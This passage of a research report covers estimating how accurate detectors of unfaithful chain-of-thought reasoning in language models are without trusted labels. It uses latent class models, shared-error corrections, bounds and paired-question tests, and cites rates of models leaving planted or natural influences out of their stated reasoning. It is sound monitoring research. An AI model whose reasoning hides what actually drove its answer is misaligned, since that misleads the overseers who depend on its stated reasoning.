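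Strong assumptions can also replace missing tests. Duan and colleagues prove that a single error-prone test can be enough if prevalence follows a logistic (S-shaped) curve as some measured feature changes. The feature must take at least four values and affect prevalence, and the test's accuracy must not vary with it. The flag rate then levels off at the false-alarm rate at one end and at the sensitivity at the other. A researcher could try this with hint strength as the feature, but the answer would depend on prevalence following exactly the assumed curve.

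### Three or more tests in one group

With three tests, researchers don't need a second group. Suppose a third detector has a sensitivity of 0.60 and a specificity of 0.90, and everyone's errors are independent. In group A the covariances would be 0.1092 for detectors 1 and 2, 0.084 for 1 and 3, and 0.078 for 2 and 3. Then

C₁₂ × C₁₃ / C₂₃ = π × (1 − π) × J₁² = 0.1176.

The share of chains that all three detectors flag gives the remaining equation, which yields a prevalence of 0.40. J₁ is therefore the square root of 0.1176/0.24, or 0.70. If the third detector were useless, the last two covariances would be zero and the method would fail, even though there are seven proportions for seven unknowns.

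Lim and colleagues apply the three-test model to X-rays of 1,692 men who worked in asbestos mines and mills. Three radiologists looked for thickening of the lining of the lungs. With radiologist A as the reference, B and C had sensitivities of 52.3% and 60.2%. The model raised these to 63.1% and 73.5%, because it estimated that A caught only 75.1% of cases. But all three read the same images, so the true sensitivities could be lower if none of the radiologists could see some cases.

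#### The Dawid–Skene algorithm

In 1979, Dawid and Skene published a way to fit this kind of model when several fallible people label the same cases. For detectors with yes-or-no verdicts it works as follows:

1. Give each chain a starting probability of being unfaithful, such as the share of detectors that flag it.
2. Treat these probabilities as fractional labels. Their average is the estimated prevalence. A detector's sensitivity is the total probability of the chains it flags, divided by the total for all chains. Its specificity is calculated the same way from the probabilities of being faithful, using the chains it doesn't flag.
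3. Use the new prevalence and error rates to recalculate each chain's probability.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing.

Suppose the current estimates are a prevalence of 0.20 and accuracies of 0.80/0.90, 0.70/0.95 and 0.60/0.90. If detectors 1 and 2 flag a chain and detector 3 doesn't, the two possibilities have weights of

unfaithful: 0.20 × 0.80 × 0.70 × 0.40 = 0.0448,

faithful: 0.80 × 0.10 × 0.05 × 0.90 = 0.0036.

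The chain's probability of being unfaithful is 0.0448 / (0.0448 + 0.0036), or 93%. In the next round it counts as 0.93 of an unfaithful chain and 0.07 of a faithful one. A chain that only detector 1 flags has a 22% probability of being unfaithful.

This differs from a majority vote because more accurate detectors end up with more influence. The procedure is an expectation–maximisation (EM) algorithm, which never lowers the likelihood from one round to the next. It can still stop at a local maximum, so running it from several starting points is sensible. Starting from the detectors' votes usually avoids the mirror-image solution, in which the two labels are swapped, if most detectors are better than chance.

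The algorithm gives no warning when the model isn't identifiable. With only two detectors in one group, it converges to one of infinitely many solutions, determined by its starting values.

### Adding prior knowledge

If the data alone can't determine the answer, researchers can add what they already know about the tests. Joseph, Gyorkos and Coupal did this in *Bayesian Estimation of Disease Prevalence and the Parameters of Diagnostic Tests* (1995), using data on 162 Cambodian refugees who arrived in Montreal. Stool examinations found the intestinal worm *Strongyloides* in 25% of them, while a blood test was positive in 77%. This design has five unknowns and three free proportions.

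Joseph and colleagues asked experts for plausible ranges for each test and expressed them as beta distributions, which describe uncertainty about a number between 0 and 1. A beta distribution with parameters *a* and *b* is roughly equivalent to having already seen *a* successes in *a* + *b* cases. The prior for the stool examination's specificity carried as much weight as data from 75 people.

They fitted the model with a Gibbs sampler, which resembles the Dawid–Skene algorithm but uses random draws. The sampler draws true labels given the current accuracies, then draws accuracies given those labels and the priors, and repeats both steps many times. The spread of the draws shows how uncertain each estimate is. The table gives medians and 95% intervals.

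| | Before the data | After the data |
|---|---|---|
| Prevalence | 0.50 (0.03–0.98) | 0.76 (0.52–0.91) |
| Stool sensitivity | 0.24 (0.07–0.47) | 0.31 (0.22–0.44) |
| Stool specificity | 0.95 (0.89–0.99) | 0.96 (0.91–0.99) |
| Blood test sensitivity | 0.81 (0.63–0.92) | 0.89 (0.80–0.95) |
| Blood test specificity | 0.72 (0.31–0.96) | 0.67 (0.36–0.95) |

The data narrowed the estimates of the two sensitivities considerably but did little to narrow those of the specificities. Joseph and colleagues attribute this partly to the small number of uninfected people, about 39 at the median prevalence. A larger sample would include more of them, but when a model isn't identifiable, the priors strongly influence the estimates however large the sample is.

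The obvious source of a prior for an unfaithfulness detector is its measured accuracy on planted hints or human-labelled chains, but accuracy on planted cases may reveal little about accuracy on natural ones. If a detector caught 850 of 1,000 planted cases, a beta prior with parameters 850 and 150 would practically fix its sensitivity on natural cases at 0.85. A much wider prior, or several different priors, would better reflect that uncertainty.

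### Choosing tests and groups for unfaithfulness

Lim and colleagues advise choosing tests that detect the same disease in biologically different ways. For unfaithful-reasoning detectors, the closest equivalent would be to combine an LLM judge, a probe and a perturbation test, which rely on different evidence. A probe trained on the judge's verdicts would not provide separate evidence, because it would learn the judge's mistakes.

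Groups are harder to choose. Splitting a collection at random doesn't help, because both groups then have the same prevalence. Splitting it by whether the answer is correct can give groups with different prevalences. In the human-labelled chains that Angdembay and colleagues analysed, 45% of those with wrong answers were unfaithful, compared with 14% of those with right answers. But the LLM judge did worse on the chains with wrong answers, so its accuracy probably differed between the two groups.

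Even a moderate difference in a detector's accuracy between groups can distort the results. The table shows the invented example again, with one of detector 1's error rates changed in one group. The estimates come from the Hui–Walter formulas, which still assume that each detector's error rates are the same in every group.

| What really differs | Estimate for detector 1 | Estimate for detector 2 | Estimated prevalences |
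|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.80 / 0.90 | 0.70 / 0.95 | 0.40 and 0.10 |
| Detector 1's sensitivity is 0.60 in group B | 0.84 / 0.90 | 0.70 / 0.93 | 0.38 and 0.07 |
| Detector 1's specificity is 0.80 in group A | 0.80 / 0.92 | 0.57 / 0.95 | 0.50 and 0.13 |

In the middle row, the estimated sensitivity of 0.84 is higher than the true value in either group. In the last row, detector 2's sensitivity appears to fall from 0.70 to 0.57, although the detector hasn't changed. Every number looks plausible, and the model fits perfectly because it has six unknowns and six proportions, so no statistical test can reveal the problem. *Evaluation of the accuracy of the IDvet serological test for Mycoplasma bovis*, a study of an infection in New Zealand cattle, notes that others have called such models "weakly identifiable" because small errors in the assumptions can have large effects.

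A third group allows a partial check of whether accuracy is constant. If it is, D₁/D₂ must be the same for every pair of groups, apart from sampling error. A clear difference between the ratios would show that at least one detector's accuracy varies. Matching ratios would be weaker evidence that accuracy is constant, because differences in accuracy could happen to cancel out. The check doesn't test conditional independence.

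Different language models could also serve as groups, but Young's results suggest that this would fail. A detector that is better than chance and equally accurate on every model will have a higher flag rate on models with more unfaithful chains. Two such detectors with the same target would rank the models in the same order, apart from sampling error. Young's pipeline and Sonnet ranked them differently, so either the two had different targets or their accuracy varied between models. Both possibilities violate the assumptions.

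A more promising split might come from the experiment by Gema and colleagues, in which models acknowledged the same cue less often when it came through a software tool than when it was in the user's message. The rate of omissions should then differ between the two groups, while the questions and cues stay the same. Researchers would still have to check that the omissions are equally easy to detect in both groups, and the result would apply only to planted cues.

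### Trials on classifiers and LLM judges

Slote and Lee (2024), in *Online Performance Estimation with Unlabeled Data*, tested the Hui–Walter method on ordinary machine-learning classifiers. They withheld the true labels from the method and then used them to check its estimates. To make the errors more independent, they trained the two classifiers in each pair on different columns of the data.

One dataset described breast tumours, and the task was to identify the malignant ones. It had no natural groups, so Slote and Lee used clustering to divide the tumours into two groups. The other dataset contained census records, with men and women as the groups, and the task was to identify people who earned more than $50,000 a year.

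| Classifier | Estimated sensitivity / specificity | True sensitivity / specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Tumours, random forest | 0.69 / 0.96 | 0.79 / 0.97 |
| Tumours, support vector classifier | 0.55 / 0.90 | 0.55 / 0.87 |
| Income, logistic regression | 0.61 / 0.99 | 0.45 / 0.94 |
| Income, random forest | 0.79 / 0.99 | 0.52 / 0.91 |

The tumour estimates were reasonable, and the 95% intervals for the error rates contained the true values. But the estimated prevalences in the two groups were 82% and 4%, when the true figures were 64% and 12%, and neither interval contained the true value. Clustering by tumour features may have put the clear cases in one group and the ambiguous ones in the other, which would make accuracy differ between the groups.

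The income results are more worrying because the method greatly overestimated both classifiers' accuracy, and none of the four intervals for the error rates contained the true value. Shared mistakes are a likely cause, since people with a high earner's education often have a high earner's occupation too. The larger sample, 6,513 people compared with 369 tumours, narrowed the intervals but did not correct the error. Slote and Lee describe their results as promising for rough, order-of-magnitude estimates, but that seems too favourable for the income data.

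Vossler, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Judging LLMs*, study the related problem of ranking language models when the only scores come from LLM judges of unknown accuracy. They prove that with two possible scores, a single judge that is better than chance and equally accurate on every model is enough to recover the true ranking. If a judge may treat its own answers differently, two judges and four models are enough. With three or more possible scores, the ranking may be impossible to recover even from unlimited data.

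Their practical method puts priors on the judges' accuracy and varies the strength of those priors to see whether the ranking changes. The rankings were stable on some of the five benchmarks, such as a set of graduate-level science questions, but not on others, such as a set of competition mathematics problems. The method's intervals also contained the true ranks much more often than those from standard methods, which account only for sampling error. Ranking models is easier than estimating a judge's sensitivity, but varying the priors would also work for detectors.

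Rare conditions remain a problem for all these methods. Slote and Lee say their approach needs more work when prevalence is very low. If unfaithful chains made up 2% of one group and 1% of another, the flag rates of the two detectors in the invented example would differ between the groups by only 0.7 and 0.65 percentage points. With 10,000 chains in each group, the standard error of the first difference would be about 0.44 points, so the method would be dividing by very noisy numbers.

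*Latent Class Analysis*, a simulation study of tests for the parasitic disease schistosomiasis, found that latent class models performed poorly when prevalence was low. Adding some trusted labels helped when the models' assumptions were wrong. For a study of about 250 people, the paper recommends applying a gold standard to at least 50 of them, chosen at random.

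## When detectors share mistakes

The latent class estimates in the previous section require the detectors' errors to be unrelated once the true label is fixed. Two LLM judges that read the same chain of thought will often violate this requirement. Suppose half of the unfaithful chains contain a visible sign, such as a skipped step, and the other half contain none. Each judge catches 90% of the first kind and 20% of the second, and within each kind their mistakes are unrelated. Each judge then has a sensitivity of 0.55. If their mistakes were unrelated across all unfaithful chains, the judges would both miss the same chain about 20% of the time. They actually do so 32.5% of the time, because the chains that are hard for one judge are also hard for the other.

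Detectors can also raise false alarms on the same case. *Latent Class Analysis* notes that blood in the urine from some other cause could make two schistosomiasis tests falsely positive in the same patient. Similarly, a faithful reasoning chain with clumsy algebra could look suspicious to every judge.

LLM judges can also make the same mistakes for other reasons. *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts* (Chen, Rambachan and Tamer, 2026) lists shared training texts, benchmarks, synthetic data and alignment procedures, as well as distillation, which trains one model on another's outputs. Judges from different companies may therefore be less independent than they appear.

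### Adding shared errors to the model

The most direct remedy is to add two terms to the latent class model. Let c_u be the covariance of the two detectors' verdicts among unfaithful chains, and c_f their covariance among faithful ones:

P(both flag | unfaithful) = Se₁ × Se₂ + c_u,

P(both flag | faithful) = (1 − Sp₁) × (1 − Sp₂) + c_f.

Both terms are zero under conditional independence. In the example of the two judges, c_u is 0.425 − 0.55 × 0.55, or about 0.12. It can't exceed the smaller sensitivity minus the product of the two sensitivities. *Estimating sensitivity and specificity of diagnostic tests using latent class models* (Keddie, Baerenbold and colleagues, 2023) credits Vacek (1985) with this kind of correction and Dendukuri and Joseph (2001) with a Bayesian version.

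The excess agreement within a group, which the Hui–Walter method uses to work out accuracy, becomes

π × (1 − π) × J₁ × J₂ + π × c_u + (1 − π) × c_f.

Assuming independence attributes the whole sum to its first term, so shared errors make the detectors look better than they are. The table shows what the Hui–Walter formulas give when the invented detectors from the previous section share some of their errors. The detectors' true accuracies are 0.80/0.90 and 0.70/0.95, and the groups have prevalences of 0.40 and 0.10.

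| Errors | Estimate for detector 1 | Estimate for detector 2 | Estimated prevalences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.80 / 0.90 | 0.70 / 0.95 | 0.40 and 0.10 |
| A quarter of the way to full sharing | 0.85 / 0.92 | 0.75 / 0.96 | 0.39 and 0.11 |
| Halfway | 0.90 / 0.93 | 0.80 / 0.98 | 0.37 and 0.12 |
| Shared as fully as possible | 1.00 / 0.95 | 0.89 / 1.00 | 0.35 and 0.13 |

All the estimates are possible values, even in the last row. In the third row, two mediocre detectors with shared errors produce exactly the same counts as two good detectors with independent errors, so a larger sample wouldn't help distinguish the two cases.

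The covariance terms also add unknowns. Two tests in two groups have eight unknowns but only six free proportions, even if the covariances are the same in both groups. In a single group, each pair of tests needs its own two covariances, so three tests have 13 unknowns for 7 free proportions, and four have 21 for 15. The counts first match at five tests, with 31 of each, but this doesn't guarantee that the model is identifiable.

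Researchers can economise by assuming that a single hidden trait, such as how severe an infection is, affects several tests at once. This is a random-effects model. In the version that Keddie and colleagues use, the sensitivity of test j for person i is

Se_ij = 1 / (1 + exp(−(α_j + β_j × s_i))),

where s_i is the person's value on the hidden trait, drawn from a standard normal distribution, and β_j is how strongly the trait affects the test. With a median sensitivity of 0.65 and β = 1, the middle half of infected people have sensitivities between 0.48 and 0.78. For unfaithfulness detectors, the trait might be how much evidence of the real cause the text contains.

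### Different models, same fit

The random-effects model is one way to describe shared errors. Another is the finite mixture model, which assumes that some cases are so clear that every test gets them right, and that errors on the remaining cases are independent. Albert and Dodd (2004), in *A Cautionary Note on the Robustness of Latent Class Models*, showed that choosing the wrong model can bias the estimates of sensitivity, specificity and prevalence, and that with few tests, the usual measures of fit may not reveal which model is wrong. According to *Latent Class Analysis*, such models are typically very hard to tell apart with ten tests or fewer. Hardly any study of unfaithful reasoning has more detectors than that.

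Erosheva and Joutard, in *Estimating Diagnostic Error without a Gold Standard*, give a real example with six chlamydia tests on 4,583 women. The random-effects model and the finite mixture model fit almost equally well on a version of the chi-squared statistic, at 48.6 and 48.7. Yet the random-effects model estimated the sensitivity of a test called GenProbe at 0.78, and the finite mixture model at 0.89. The likelihood-ratio statistic did separate the models, at 42 and 76 respectively, where lower is better. Whether the data favored one model therefore depended on which statistic a researcher used.

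A better fit doesn't guarantee better estimates either. Erosheva and Joutard simulated 4,000 patients from the random-effects model, setting the true sensitivity of all six tests to 0.90. The two models again fitted about equally well. The finite mixture model gave an average sensitivity of 0.88. The random-effects model gave 0.94, which was further from the true value even though the data came from that model.

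Albert and Dodd advise researchers to report "a range of estimates from various models", along with standard errors. This is sensible, but the range covers only the models the researchers tried.

### Using knowledge of how the tests work

We sometimes have good reason to expect particular tests to share errors. Asselineau, Paye and colleagues (2018), in *Different latent class models were used and evaluated*, studied five tests for campylobacter, a common cause of food poisoning, on stool samples from 623 patients at two French hospitals. One test was bacterial culture, which can miss infections because the bacteria are fragile and hard to grow, and another was PCR. The other three all detected campylobacter antigens, molecules that antibodies bind to, so a sample that gave a wrong result on one of these three could easily give a wrong result on the others.

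Asselineau and colleagues compared three models. The first assumed independence, the second gave all five tests a shared random effect, and the third limited that effect to the three antigen tests. All five tests were positive in 41 patients. The first model predicted 34.2 such patients, the second 42.4 and the third 40.2. Tests of overall fit rejected the first two models but not the third. However, the third model's p-values were only just above the usual threshold, and closer checks still found unexplained dependence between two pairs of the five tests.

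In the third model, culture caught an estimated 82.1% of infections (95% interval 70.2% to 90.1%). Two of the antigen tests had estimated sensitivities and specificities above 97%. When culture served as the reference instead, the new tests looked worse on both measures.

The data supported the third model, but the idea for it came from biology. *Detecting departures from the conditional independence assumption in diagnostic latent class models* likewise recommends deciding in advance which tests are dependent, based on how they work. For unfaithfulness detectors, a natural starting point would be an effect shared by all the LLM judges but not by probes or perturbation tests. Such a grouping is easier to justify for antigen tests, because biologists know what those tests react to, while nobody knows exactly what makes a judge flag a chain.

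#### The odd one out looks worse

Keddie and colleagues used simulations to measure what happens when researchers make wrong assumptions about how tests' errors are related. They generated 1,000 datasets for each scenario, each with 500 people and five tests. Four of the tests were antibody tests that could share errors. The fifth resembled a culture test, with a specificity of 0.99 and errors unrelated to the others'.

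When the antibody tests shared errors among infected people and the model ignored this, it underestimated the specificity of the culture-like test. The 95% interval for that specificity contained the true value in only 8.3% of the datasets, compared with 96.9% for a model that allowed for shared errors. The model that ignored them still estimated the antibody tests' specificities well. It probably treated infected people missed by all four antibody tests as healthy, so the culture-like test's correct detections of those infections counted as false positives.

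This should worry anyone who combines several LLM judges with one probe. Suppose the two invented detectors are judges that share errors halfway, and the third is a probe with independent errors and a true accuracy of 0.60/0.90. At a prevalence of 0.40, the three-test formulas overestimate the judges' accuracy at 0.90/0.93 and 0.80/0.98, and underestimate the probe's at 0.57/0.86. A team that trusted these figures might discard the probe, the only detector that had picked up information unavailable to the judges. *Insights into latent class analysis of diagnostic test performance* (2007), which derives formulas for three tests, concludes that the estimates "clearly have no basis" when independence fails.

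Keddie and colleagues recommend allowing for dependence between tests even when it is only a possibility. Allowing for it among infected people reduced efficiency by at most 2% when the tests were independent. The most general model, which also allowed for dependence among uninfected people, had convergence problems in 3% to 13% of the datasets. Assuming independence was still much better than treating the culture-like test as perfect.

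The choice of assumption also affects estimates from real data. Keddie and colleagues reanalysed five tests for melioidosis on 320 Thai patients. They estimated culture's sensitivity at 61% assuming the tests made errors independently, 74% assuming the antibody tests shared errors only among uninfected patients, and 67% assuming the antibody tests shared errors among both infected and uninfected patients.

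### The Hui–Walter method on real detectors

Young published enough detail to try the Hui–Walter method on two real unfaithfulness detectors, his pipeline and Claude Sonnet 4. He didn't do this himself, so the estimates below are this report's own calculation from his published counts, with each kind of hint as a group.

| Hint | Pipeline flags | Sonnet flags | Both flag | Both, if verdicts were unrelated |
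|---|---|---|---|---|
| Professor | 2.8% | 46.1% | 2.7% | 1.3% |
| Earlier answer | 31.4% | 64.5% | 23.4% | 20.2% |
| Metadata | 39.6% | 30.1% | 20.2% | 11.9% |
| Stolen key | 11.6% | 20.6% | 7.3% | 2.4% |
| Grader | 19.4% | 22.3% | 11.2% | 4.3% |

The method fails on the professor and grader hints. The pipeline's flag rate rises from 2.8% on professor hints to 19.4% on grader hints, while Sonnet's falls from 46.1% to 22.3%. If each detector is equally accurate on both kinds of hint, these opposite changes mean that one of them has a negative Youden's J. But within each kind of hint, the two detectors agree more often than chance, which under independence means that their Js have the same sign. These conclusions contradict each other, so the formula for the squared difference in prevalence gives a negative number.

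The same thing happens with three other pairs of hints: professor with metadata, professor with stolen key, and earlier answer with metadata. The other six pairs do produce estimates, shown here as sensitivity / specificity, with the hint that has the higher estimated prevalence listed first.

| Pair of hints | Pipeline | Sonnet | Estimated prevalences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metadata, stolen key | 0.94 / 1.06 | 0.48 / 0.85 | 0.46 and 0.18 |
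| Earlier answer, grader | 0.35 / 0.93 | 0.77 / 1.22 | 0.87 and 0.45 |
| Metadata, grader | 0.85 / 1.08 | 0.48 / 0.88 | 0.51 and 0.30 |
| Earlier answer, professor | 0.46 / 1.02 | 0.74 / 0.57 | 0.70 and 0.10 |
| Grader, stolen key | 1.58 / 1.04 | 0.52 / 0.83 | 0.14 and 0.10 |
| Earlier answer, stolen key | 0.36 / 0.97 | 0.75 / 0.99 | 0.85 and 0.26 |

Five of the six rows include an impossible value. The first two rows also contradict each other, since the pipeline is far more sensitive than the other detector in one row and far less sensitive in the other.

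Where unfaithful chains are more common, a flag is more likely to be right, so the other detector should confirm it at least as often. The method estimates that unfaithful chains are more common with earlier-answer hints than with grader hints, but the pipeline confirmed only 36% of Sonnet's flags on the earlier-answer hints, compared with 50% on the grader hints. The formulas can reproduce that pattern only with a false-alarm rate below zero, which is why they give impossible values. Sampling error could explain the result for the grader and stolen-key pair, where the flag rates are close, but it probably doesn't explain the results for the other four pairs.

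The last row looks plausible, although the same detectors give nonsensical results on every other pair. A researcher who had collected only earlier-answer and stolen-key hints could have published that row without seeing any sign of a problem.

#### Which assumption failed

Shared errors can't be the whole explanation. They don't change how often each detector flags chains overall, so the ratio of the two detectors' changes in flag rate should still be the same for every pair of hints. But the pipeline's rate changes about three times as much as Sonnet's between metadata and stolen-key hints, and less than a third as much between earlier-answer and grader hints.

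So at least one of the other assumptions is wrong. The detectors may have different targets, as Young believes, or at least one may be more accurate on some hints than on others. For example, a keyword search may do well on professor hints because few chains can refer to a professor without using an obvious phrase, but do badly on metadata hints, which a model can describe in many ways.

We can't tell from the counts which of these happened. At the extremes, we could assume that either detector is perfect and calculate the other's sensitivity and specificity from the same counts.

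| Account | Professor hints | Grader hints |
|---|---|---|
| Sonnet is always right | Pipeline 0.06 / 0.998 | Pipeline 0.50 / 0.90 |
| The pipeline is always right | Sonnet 0.96 / 0.55 | Sonnet 0.58 / 0.86 |

Both accounts reproduce every count exactly, and both satisfy conditional independence, since a perfect detector has no errors to share. Neither is believable, but countless less extreme accounts fit just as well, including many in which the two detectors share errors. This is because, when accuracy can differ between kinds of hint, each kind has five unknowns and only three free proportions.

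### Proving that some detector is wrong

The same counts can still show that at least one judge fell below a minimum standard. *No-Knowledge Alarms for Misaligned LLMs-as-Judges* (Corrada-Emmanuel, 2025) starts from the observation that two judges who disagree about a case can't both be right. A researcher sets the standard, goes through every possible number of cases with each true label, and checks whether all the judges could have met it. If they couldn't all have met it for any of those numbers, at least one must have failed. This test requires no assumption about shared errors and never produces a false alarm, provided that a true label exists for each case.

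The detectors' counts on Young's professor hints trigger such an alarm. Suppose both detectors have a sensitivity and a specificity of at least 0.60. The pipeline flagged 56 of the 2,034 chains, so at most 56/0.60, or 93, can be unfaithful. Sonnet flagged 937. With a specificity of at least 0.60, it can have flagged at most 40% of the faithful chains, so at least 206 chains must be unfaithful. These limits contradict each other, so if the two detectors have the same target, at least one has a sensitivity or specificity below 0.60 on these hints.

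The alarm doesn't identify which detector failed, and its absence doesn't show that either is accurate. On the grader hints, if the truly unfaithful chains were exactly the 318 that both detectors flagged, both would have perfect sensitivity, and specificity would be 0.91 for the pipeline and 0.88 for Sonnet. Both could also be far less accurate. Two detectors that always made the same mistakes would never disagree, so the alarm is least useful when detectors share mistakes, which is also when their agreement is most likely to mislead.

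Corrada-Emmanuel's demonstration used 25 comparisons of chatbot answers, graded by GPT-4 and by a group of researchers. The alarm showed that the two graders couldn't both have been right more than half the time on every type of verdict. The answer key, a majority vote of human experts, confirmed this. Corrada-Emmanuel also points out that the test itself may be at fault, because there may be no single correct answer key. The alarm should be read this way if Young is right that his two detectors have different targets.

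### Bounds that allow any shared errors

If LLM judges' errors may be related in any way, a panel's verdicts can't tell us anything about prevalence without further information. Any pattern of verdicts could come from judges whose verdicts have no connection with the truth, so the prevalence could be anything from 0 to 100%. Assuming that judges flag unfaithful chains at least as often as faithful ones doesn't help, because useless judges flag both equally often. Chen and colleagues prove that any 95% confidence interval valid in all these cases must run from 0 to 100% at least 90% of the time. Asking the same judge more often or adding more judges can't change this.

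Outside evidence about accuracy does help. If a detector's sensitivity is at least a and its specificity at least b, and it flags a share w of the chains,

(w + b − 1) / b ≤ prevalence ≤ w / a,

with the limits cut off at 0 and 1. For instance, a detector flags 24% of chains, and trusted labels show that its sensitivity is at least 0.70 and its specificity at least 0.85. The prevalence then lies between 0.09/0.85 and 0.24/0.70, or between 11% and 34%. The range is wide, but it remains valid however the detector's errors relate to anyone else's.

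A researcher with several judges can apply the same reasoning to any rule for combining them, such as "flagged by both". The rule needs its own minimum accuracy, and calculating it by multiplying the judges' individual accuracies would assume independence again. Chen and colleagues also recommend recording which judge gave each label. A simple vote count treats flags from two judges known to be reliable the same as flags from two that aren't, even though the first pair's flags are stronger evidence. When three language models labelled toxic comments, using each model's own accuracy instead of only the number of votes roughly halved the width of the range.

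These bounds are only as accurate as the values of a and b, and values that came from planted hints may not hold for natural cases.

### Modelling how judges influence the count

Bounds may be too wide to be useful, and they don't say which individual chains are unfaithful. Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models*, instead estimate the dependence between judges and use it to infer each label. Their model comes from physics, where it describes how neighbouring magnetic particles tend to line up. Write v_j = 1 if judge j flags a chain and 0 if not. Among chains with true label y, a pattern of verdicts has probability proportional to

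exp(sum over judges of h_j × v_j + sum over pairs of W_jk × v_j × v_k).

Here h_j controls how readily judge j flags a chain, and W_jk is the coupling between judges j and k. Both parameters may depend on y. For two judges with h = 0 and a coupling of 1, the pattern in which both flag has weight 2.72, and the other three patterns each have weight 1. The share of chains that both judges flag is then 48%, compared with 42% if they had the same individual flag rates but no coupling.

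Ignoring shared errors makes agreement between detectors look like stronger evidence than it is. Suppose 20% of chains are unfaithful and the two invented detectors both flag a chain. If their errors are independent, the chain has a 97% probability of being unfaithful. That probability falls to 85% if the overlap in their errors is halfway between independence and the maximum possible, and to 78% at the maximum, the same as if only the second detector had been run.

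Dependence between judges can also carry information. Balasubramanian and colleagues describe an extreme case in which every judge flags half of all chains whatever the true label, so each is useless alone. But the judges nearly all vote the same way on chains with one label and split on chains with the other. A method that uses how strongly the judges agree makes almost no errors once the panel is large enough, while a method that assumes independence gets no information from the votes, however many judges there are. A second theorem shows that independence-based methods can keep mislabeling a constant share of chains even when every judge is better than chance.

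With six language models as judges, their method outperformed standard ones such as Dawid–Skene at judging relevance, toxicity and summary quality. None of these tasks involved detecting unfaithful reasoning. Albert and Dodd's warning also applies, because the method has to learn the couplings from the same unlabelled votes, and a different model of the dependence might fit those votes equally well but give different accuracy estimates. Neither this method nor any other way of weighting the votes can reveal an influence that left no trace in the text.

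### Pairing detectors that use different evidence

It may be better to choose detectors that have less reason to share errors, such as an LLM judge and an activation probe. The judge could miss a smooth rationalisation that still leaves a signal in the activations, and clumsy wording that leads the judge to flag faithful reasoning needn't affect the probe.

There is little direct evidence that detectors share mistakes. Angdembay and colleagues found almost no relation between a judge's scores and a probe's on Llama's chains with incorrect answers, but this doesn't show that their errors are independent. If errors are independent, two accurate detectors should still agree fairly often because both follow the truth, while two weak ones would agree little more often than chance. With J values of 0.2 and 0.3 and a prevalence of 45%, independent errors would produce a correlation of only about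 0.06. A sample of 144 chains is too small to distinguish that from zero or from the correlation that a modest amount of shared error would produce.

Detectors that use different evidence can still make mistakes for the same reason. If wrong answers or difficult subjects make the judge more likely to flag a chain and also raise the probe's score, the two will wrongly flag the same faithful chains. Researchers can check for this by measuring agreement separately for chains with correct and incorrect answers, or within a single subject.

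Detectors that use different evidence can also be measuring different things, which a latent class model doesn't allow. Even if both target unfaithful reasoning in general, each may be better at catching a different kind. Suppose the judge catches 90% of unfaithful chains with visible signs and 20% of the rest, while the probe catches 30% and 80%. If the two kinds are equally common, each detector has a sensitivity of 0.55, but both catch only 21.5% of the unfaithful chains, compared with 30% under independence. The covariance is negative, so a model that assumes independence would tend to underestimate the accuracy of both detectors.

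Researchers can measure the covariance on planted cases, because they already have labels for them. If a judge and a probe often miss the same planted hints, the assumption that their errors are independent on natural cases would be hard to defend. The covariance may differ on natural cases, but the estimate from planted cases could still inform a wide prior for it.

Trusted labels for some of the natural cases would help more. Albert and Dodd later considered studies in which some patients also receive a gold-standard test. According to NIH's *Evaluating Diagnostics in the Absence of a Gold Standard*, they found that having gold-standard results for even a small percentage of patients made the estimates insensitive to the assumed dependence between tests.

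## Sampling and checking natural cases

When detectors share mistakes, their agreement can't establish how accurate they are, but trusted labels for even a few natural cases would help a lot. To get those labels, researchers have to decide how to establish that a natural chain of thought is unfaithful and which chains to check. If they check only the chains that the detector flagged, a mediocre detector can look as if it misses almost nothing.

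### Contradictory answers to paired questions

Sometimes a model's answers show that something is wrong with its reasoning. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful* tested 16 models on 4,834 pairs of questions such as "Is X larger than Y?" and "Is Y larger than X?" The questions compared facts about mostly obscure items, such as the release dates of films and the latitudes of places. In each pair, the correct answer to one question is Yes and the correct answer to the other is No. The researchers asked each model every question ten times, requested step-by-step reasoning, and planted nothing in the prompts.

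They called a pair unfaithful if it met three criteria:

1. The model's accuracy on the two questions differed by at least 50 percentage points.
2. Across all questions with the same property and comparison, such as "shorter book", the model's share of Yes answers was at least 5 percentage points away from half.
3. The question it did worse on was the one where that general bias pointed to the wrong answer.

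The first criterion is the same as requiring at least 15 of the 20 responses to give the same answer. If the accuracy is a on the question whose correct answer is Yes and b on the other, the responses contain 10a + 10(1 − b) Yes answers, which is 15 when a − b = 0.5.

The table gives the share of unfaithful pairs for each model, and the shares with a looser and a stricter first criterion.

| Model | Unfaithful pairs (95% interval) | 40-point gap | 60-point gap |
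|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 13.49% (12.57–14.47) | 17.0% | 10.2% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 7.42% (6.68–8.16) | 10.1% | 5.4% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 6.54% (5.85–7.24) | 7.6% | 5.6% |
| Qwen 32B | 4.50% (3.92–5.09) | 6.8% | 3.0% |
| Llama 3.1 70B (pretrained only) | 3.25% (2.76–3.74) | 4.2% | 2.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2.17% (1.76–2.60) | 2.9% | 1.6% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 2.09% (1.70–2.49) | 3.2% | 1.3% |
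| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1.84% (1.47–2.23) | 2.5% | 1.3% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 1.23% (0.92–1.55) | 1.6% | 0.9% |
| ChatGPT-4o | 0.49% (0.31–0.70) | 0.4% | 0.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet v2 | 0.45% (0.29–0.65) | 0.5% | 0.2% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.37% (0.22–0.55) | 0.4% | 0.3% |
| GPT-4o (August 2024) | 0.37% (0.22–0.55) | 0.4% | 0.3% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 64,000 thinking tokens | 0.25% (0.12–0.39) | 0.2% | 0.2% |
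| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.14% (0.06–0.27) | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 1,024 thinking tokens | 0.04% (0.00–0.10) | 0.0% | 0.0% |

These models date from 2024 and 2025, so the rates may not apply to newer ones. The ranking stayed nearly the same at every threshold the researchers tried. They report no changes, but Claude 3.5 Haiku and Gemini 1.5 Pro swap places when the required gap is 60 points. ChatGPT-4o's rate is slightly lower with the looser criterion, which shouldn't happen on the same data, so the columns may come from slightly different runs.

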